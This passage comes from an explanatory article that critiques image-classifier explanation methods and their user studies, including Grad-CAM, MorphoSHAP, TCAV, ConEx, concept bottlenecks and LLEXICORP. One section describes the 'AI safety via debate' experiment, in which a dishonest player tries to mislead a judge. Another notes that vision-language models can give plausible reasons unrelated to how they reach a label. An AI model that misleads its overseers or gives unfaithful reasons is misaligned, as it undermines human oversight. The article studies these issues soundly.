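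The order of the two phases is also a problem. The dermatologists first judged all the images with the AI's answers and later judged the same images with explanations. They may have improved because they had seen the images before or had more practice. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the research they cite concerns radiology. Practice could help even someone who remembers none of the images. If half of the dermatologists had started with the explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

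*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time.

This is weak evidence that the maps explained anything. The radiologists had already seen every image once, which could account for some of the time saved and perhaps some of the accuracy. Nady and colleagues also describe no condition in which the radiologists saw only the AI's answer. A bright patch on a possible tumour may reveal that answer, and in a test on 912 images the AI got 905 right, so radiologists who just followed such hints could have done extremely well.

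The 912 test images also came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, and images from the same patient tend to resemble each other, so there were fewer independent cases than images. The maps may still have helped the radiologists find very small nodules, for which knowing where to look may be all they need. Including a group that saw the AI's answer without the maps would have made it possible to check this.

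### Six pixels and a judge

In all these experiments people could see the whole image, so a map could do little more than direct their attention. Hiding all but a few pixels is a more direct test of pixels as evidence. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) did this in *AI safety via debate*. The paper proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly, in which two systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is right.

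Their experiment used 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players could see the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One tried to get the judge to choose the right digit, and the other a wrong one. The players were search programs that looked ahead at how the judge would respond.

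| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Judge's accuracy with pixels chosen by the players |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Four pixels from the debate were much more informative than six random ones, even though one of the players was trying to mislead the judge. Suppose the players dispute whether a digit is a 7 or a 1. A bright pixel at the far left of the top bar is easy to explain if the digit is a 7 but hard to explain if it is a plain vertical 1. The honest player can look for pixels like this, which the dishonest player can't remove.

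So a handful of pixels can be good evidence for a label, but we can infer very little from this result about what a person could do with them. The judge was a network trained extensively to recognise digits from scattered pixels, and the experiment included no human judges. People may be far worse at such a task, as they were with the 51-pixel remnants that Carter and colleagues showed them.

The pixels in the debate also differ from an attribution because the players choose them to win an argument about which digit is in the image, not to report what a classifier used.

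Irving and colleagues also describe an informal game for people, in which two players argue to a judge about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can see only one pixel, but the players can describe what is in the photograph. One might say that a certain spot is part of a dark ear, and the other that it is pale background. A single pixel can then settle their disagreement, because the players have already told the judge what a dark or pale pixel there would mean.

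## Explaining by regions, shapes, concepts or words instead

In the cat-and-dog game, one pixel could settle the argument because the players had already told the judge what it would mean. Some explanations are meant to supply that meaning by assigning contributions to regions, shapes or named features instead of pixels. This makes them shorter and easier to read. But a person or program has to decide where each region ends or what to call each feature, and that decision can be wrong even if every contribution is correct.

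### Regions

The simplest larger unit is a square patch, like the sixteen squares in the baseball table. Another unit is the superpixel, a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Its borders tend to follow visible edges. A 224-by-224 photograph divided into 50 superpixels has about a thousand pixels in each.

Shapley values are more practical to calculate with fewer units. Sixteen squares form only 65,536 different sets, so a program that classifies a thousand images per second could calculate the exact values in about a minute.

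But merging pixels also changes how Shapley values divide the credit. Take three white pixels, a black baseline and this score:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Any one of the three pixels is enough for the full score of 1. As separate players they get 1/3 each, so the first two get 2/3 in total. If those two are joined into a superpixel, there are two players, and each gets 1/2. The pair's credit falls by 1/6, although neither the image nor the classifier has changed. In a photograph, dividing the grass into twenty superpixels instead of two could similarly change how much credit the ball gets. The grouping makes no difference only for simple functions, such as a linear score.

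Superpixels follow colour boundaries, which don't always match the boundaries of objects. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) note in *MorphoSHAP* that a superpixel may split one structure or merge several. It might, for example, merge a white ball with the white shirt behind it. Like a pixel, a superpixel also comes without a description.

### Shapes with names

MorphoSHAP uses shapes that a program can describe. In the simplest version, it converts the photograph to shades of grey and picks a brightness level. It marks all the pixels at least as bright as that level, finds the connected areas among them, and fills any holes in each area to make a shape. It does the same with the darker pixels, then repeats the procedure for other levels. Any two shapes are either separate or one inside the other, so they form a tree. In the baseball photograph, the bright ball might be one shape and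 the darker stitching a smaller shape inside it.

The program drops shapes that overlap too much with others and describes the rest by size and geometry. There are eight sizes, from less than 1% of the image to at least half of it. A shape is "elongated" if the tightest rectangle around it is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide. Otherwise it may be a circle, a triangle, a rectangle, another polygon or "complex". The program can choose the name using either fixed rules or a small neural network. A ball 100 pixels across covers about 16% of the baseball photograph, so the program would describe it as a circle of the fourth size.

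MorphoSHAP then estimates Shapley values with the shapes as players, replacing absent shapes with mid-grey. It summarizes the results in a sentence, for example that a large elongated structure and a small circular one mainly support the label.

MorphoSHAP greys out the pixels inside a shape and doesn't use the shape's name in its calculation. "An elongated structure supports the label" therefore means that the pixels in an elongated area raised the score, perhaps because they were red rather than because the area was elongated. The three invented networks that responded to red thread, curved thread or both could all get the same sentence about the stitching.

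Nested shapes cause another difficulty. A pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is present, so the program never greys out the stitching while the ball is visible. Suppose the score is 0 with both shapes absent, 1 with only the stitching present and 7 whenever the ball is present. If the stitching comes first, it adds 1 and the ball adds 6. If the ball comes first, it adds 7 and the stitching adds nothing. On average, the stitching gets 0.5 and the ball 6.5. Erasing the stitching from the visible ball might lower the score by 4 points, but the calculation doesn't include that case.

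The sentence can also be wrong about size. The program adds up the contributions of all shapes with the same geometry, but takes the size from the largest of them. For example, if a bat covers a fifth of the picture and contributes −0.2, and four short pieces of stitching contribute 0.15 each, the elongated shapes total +0.4. The program would then report that a large elongated structure supports the label, although the only large one counted against it. Even a fixed template can therefore misreport the Shapley values, although Prabhakaran and colleagues say that theirs keep the text strictly faithful to them.

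### How MorphoSHAP performed

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with ten other methods or variants on five image collections, using the deletion and insertion tests. It had the best result in seven of the ten comparisons. These are some of the averages over three networks, for ImageNet and for a collection of satellite images called EuroSAT:

| | ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | EuroSAT, deletion | EuroSAT, insertion |
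|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 | 0.876 | 0.116 | 0.885 |
| ShapBPT | 0.175 | 0.792 | 0.330 | 0.633 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.144 | 0.435 | 0.197 | 0.277 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.685 | 0.453 | 0.555 |

The comparison is uneven because the test deletes and restores whole shapes for MorphoSHAP, but pixels or other regions for the other methods. If an image has ten shapes and the top-ranked one covers 60% of it, the first tenth of the insertion test restores 60% of the pixels, compared with 10% for a pixel method. Large units can therefore make the score rise or fall quickly even if the ranking is no better. Restoring the same number of pixels at each step would have been fairer.

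The names are also unreliable. On 493 photographs of traffic signs, whose shapes are fixed by law, MorphoSHAP found and correctly named the shape in 74% of cases when it used the neural network and 57% when it used the rules.

If the names were reliable, they would solve one problem with pixels by letting us compare a small circle in one photograph with a small circle in the next. Prabhakaran and colleagues use such comparisons to describe whole classes. However, their supplement gives two different figures for how often rectangles were the main support for the label "street sign", 46.2% in the text and 10.0% in a table. Also, a small circle can be a wheel, an eye or a clock, so adding up small circles may combine things the network treats differently.

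In one study, 43 people tried to name the object in a photograph while seeing only the part that a method ranked highest. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM and 85.6% with ShapBPT. When they saw the complete heat maps side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials.

Participants had to recognise the object, so even a map that didn't depend on the classifier could have done well. They didn't have to predict the classifier's answers or find its mistakes. They also judged heat maps, so the study didn't test whether the shape names, the method's main novelty, help people.

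### Concepts as directions

Words like "stitching" and "striped" are more informative than "elongated", but simple measurements of an outline can't detect stitching or stripes. Concept-based methods look for such features in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the pixels and the scores. The best-known early method is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. They average 4 and 2 for example images with stitching, and 1 and 1 for other images. The difference, (3, 1), is a direction that stands for stitching. The original method finds the direction by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, but the idea is the same. It then measures how the label's score S changes when the activations a₁ and a₂ move slightly in the direction v:

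v₁ · ∂S/∂a₁ + v₂ · ∂S/∂a₂

If the slopes for one photograph are 0.5 and −0.2, the result is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.3, so more "stitching" would raise the score for "baseball". The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this number is positive, such as 90 out of 100 baseball photographs. A statistical test also checks that directions from randomly chosen images don't give similar results.

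A TCAV result describes a class, so it doesn't measure how much the stitching contributed in one photograph. It also depends on the example photographs. If most of those with stitching also show a leather glove, the direction will partly represent gloves. Someone also has to choose stitching as a concept to test, so TCAV won't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. A language model lists visual attributes for each label, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a separate program marks where each attribute appears in the images. The direction for an attribute is the difference between the average activations of 100 marked segments with that attribute and 100 with other attributes. Using only the segments reduces the effect of their surroundings on the direction.

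To explain a label, ConEx makes a heat map for each concept. The map is bright where the network both detects the concept and uses that area for the label. ConEx then blanks out the concept's area and weights the concept by the proportional fall in the label's probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a weight of 1/3. It adds the weighted maps into one heat map, but the reader can also look at each concept's map separately.

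On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, ConEx's overall map scored 59.1 on the insertion test, compared with 58.0 for the best of eight other methods and 49.1 for integrated gradients. So using concepts didn't make the map worse at ranking pixels. But ConEx can't replace pixel attribution, because it builds its maps from ordinary pixel attributions computed by layer-wise relevance propagation.

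The way ConEx selects concepts is a more serious limitation. ConEx keeps an attribute only if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and overlaps sufficiently with the object. Mown grass lies outside the ball, so ConEx would probably discard it, even for a network that recognises baseballs mainly by the grass. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their maps exclude spurious correlations, but it is a defect for a developer who is looking for them.

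In a user study of ConEx, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5% and 34.3% with two older concept methods. People could therefore recognise ConEx's concepts more easily, but the study didn't test whether the concepts helped them understand the network. ConEx also can't yet show where a concept appears in a single image for vision transformers, a widely used type of network that mixes information from all parts of the image.

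### Letting people correct the concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first computes concepts from the image, then computes the label from those concepts alone. A person can change a concept's value, which is called an intervention, and see how the label changes. Because the concepts determine the label, explaining the label by the concepts is faithful by design. But it is still as hard to explain how the network computes a concept from the pixels.

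In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such models with 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant classified ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's label and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each value with a slider. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

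The group without heat maps gave 45 correct answers out of 60 (75.0%), and the group with them gave 49 out of 60 (81.7%; p = 0.09 in a one-sided test for improvement). A difference of four answers could easily be due to chance or to the skill of the people in each group. The result is still a reason to test concepts and heat maps together, since a heat map can show where the model found a concept such as "plaque". Both groups had concepts and sliders, so the experiment can't show whether those helped.

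Furby and colleagues also found signs of over-trust. When participants did not use the sliders, they agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images, although the model was right on only 70% of the images overall. But people have more reason to use the sliders when the model looks wrong, so the model may have been right more often on the images where they did not use them. In that case, some of this trust was justified.

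Only 14 of the 93 changes that participants made with the sliders changed the model's label. The changes generally made the concepts more accurate but not the label, so the model apparently weighted the concepts differently from the experts. Someone can therefore know every concept the model detected without knowing how the model uses them.

In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with suggestions from a model that took pictures of the cards as input. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. With an accurate model, people who saw the concepts made the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. Across both models, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.042). When people used the sliders, they agreed with the model 86.7%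 of the time instead of 77.1%, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

Blackjack is unusually well suited to explanation by concepts because a short list of facts about the cards determines the best move. Nobody has a similarly complete list for classifying skin lesions or baseballs.

### Adding up evidence from patches

Another kind of classifier is designed so that its score is a sum over small parts of the image. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*, used one to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The network looks at overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels, assigns each an amount of evidence eᵢ, and averages these over all n patches:

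S = (1/n) Σ eᵢ

If there were only four patches, with evidence of 6, 2, 0 and 0, the score would be 2, and the first patch would contribute 1.5 of it. The network adds up these contributions to get its score, so nobody has to choose a baseline or a rule for dividing the credit. Training also penalises nonzero evidence, which leaves only a few patches to look at.

The drawback is that the network can't relate distant patches to each other. It could detect a piece of stitching, but if the ball is 100 pixels wide, it couldn't check whether two rows of stitching curve around the same ball. Early diabetic eye damage suits this design because the signs are small, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels. The network classified 90.6% of test images correctly, about the same as a standard ResNet-50, though it missed 29% of the diseased eyes. Ophthalmologists had marked damage in 96.0% of the regions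 it highlighted.

Six ophthalmologists then did three grading tasks: one without help, one with the AI's label and confidence, and one with those plus up to 12 boxes around the strongest patches. Each task had 60 photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on 75%. Djoumessi and colleagues report that the system improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and reduced grading time by about 25%.

These results are promising, but three of the six ophthalmologists were also authors of the study. The main figures also measure the system as a whole, so they don't separate the effect of the boxes from that of the label. In the neurosurgeons' experiment, the label produced most of the improvement. Still, the boxes plausibly help, because an ophthalmologist can recognise a haemorrhage in a small patch without being told what it is, while a lay person would see only a red dot.

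### Explanations in sentences

Language models can now explain another network's label in ordinary sentences, the easiest kind of explanation to read. In *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025), a program finds the five internal detectors that contributed most to a label and the photographs that activate each one most strongly. The language model GPT-4o names each detector based on those photographs. It then explains how each named pattern relates to the image and the label, and combines the results into a paragraph.

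For a photograph labelled "American chameleon", the "lizards" detector accounted for 41% of the relevance of these five detectors, and the "elongated green leaves or stems" detector accounted for 21%. This is useful to know because the second detector responds to the background.

A photograph labelled "cheeseburger" shows how the translation can go wrong. One important detector was most active on pictures of sticks and matchsticks, so the language model named it "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". In this photograph, the detector responded to French fries. The language model's explanation was that fries are often served with cheeseburgers, which supports the label. But the network may not rely on that association, and might respond just as well to matchsticks beside the burger. Replacing the fries with matchsticks and running the classifier again would test this.

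Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations of eight images. In 75% of the ratings, the volunteers agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction. They agreed only 61% of the time that a detector's description matched the highlighted area. This figure was 85% for the most important detector and between 52% and 58% for the other four. The ratings measure whether the text fits the pictures and sounds reasonable, so they can't show whether the matchsticks would have worked.

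A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, can give a label and a reason for it without any of these steps. But the reason is also generated text, and the model may produce it by a different process than the label. A sensible reason such as "because of the red stitching" is therefore weak evidence that the stitching affected the label.

Researchers can test such reasons by editing the images. Suppose a model labels 100 photographs "baseball" and the reason it generates is always the stitching. If erasing the stitching changes only 10 labels while replacing the grass changes 60, the reason is misleading for most of the photographs. The second edit is necessary because none of the reasons included the grass.

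### Small patterns in large units

Larger units are easier to read, but they can hide the small patterns that a classifier relies on. A region can be more informative than a pixel, however, when many tiny changes add up. The faint change that fooled the linear classifier moved each pixel value by 1/255 and the lead of "baseball" by 5.9 points. If the weights are spread evenly, a ball that covers 16% of the photograph accounts for about 0.9 of those points, so the ball's total would change noticeably even though each pixel's contribution would barely change.

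The explanation becomes misleading when somebody names the region. "The circle now contributes 0.9 points more" is correct, but the circle looks the same as before, and its roundness did not cause the change. The cause is a pattern of tiny differences across the whole image, including the ball and the grass. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that MorphoSHAP may work less well when a label depends on fine texture.

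An explanation by concepts can miss such a pattern altogether, because a list of ordinary words has no entry for it. One remedy would be to report how much the list leaves unexplained. If the score for "baseball" is 7.5 points above the baseline and the named concepts account for 5 of them, the explanation should include the other 2.5 as "unknown". A large remainder would show that the network relies on something the words don't cover. A small remainder wouldn't rule this out, because a concept can get credit for an unnamed pattern in the same place.

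The name therefore needs to be tested separately from the contribution. Recolouring the stitching, for example, would test the word "red", but only if the rest of the image stays unchanged, since even a faint change elsewhere might alter the label.
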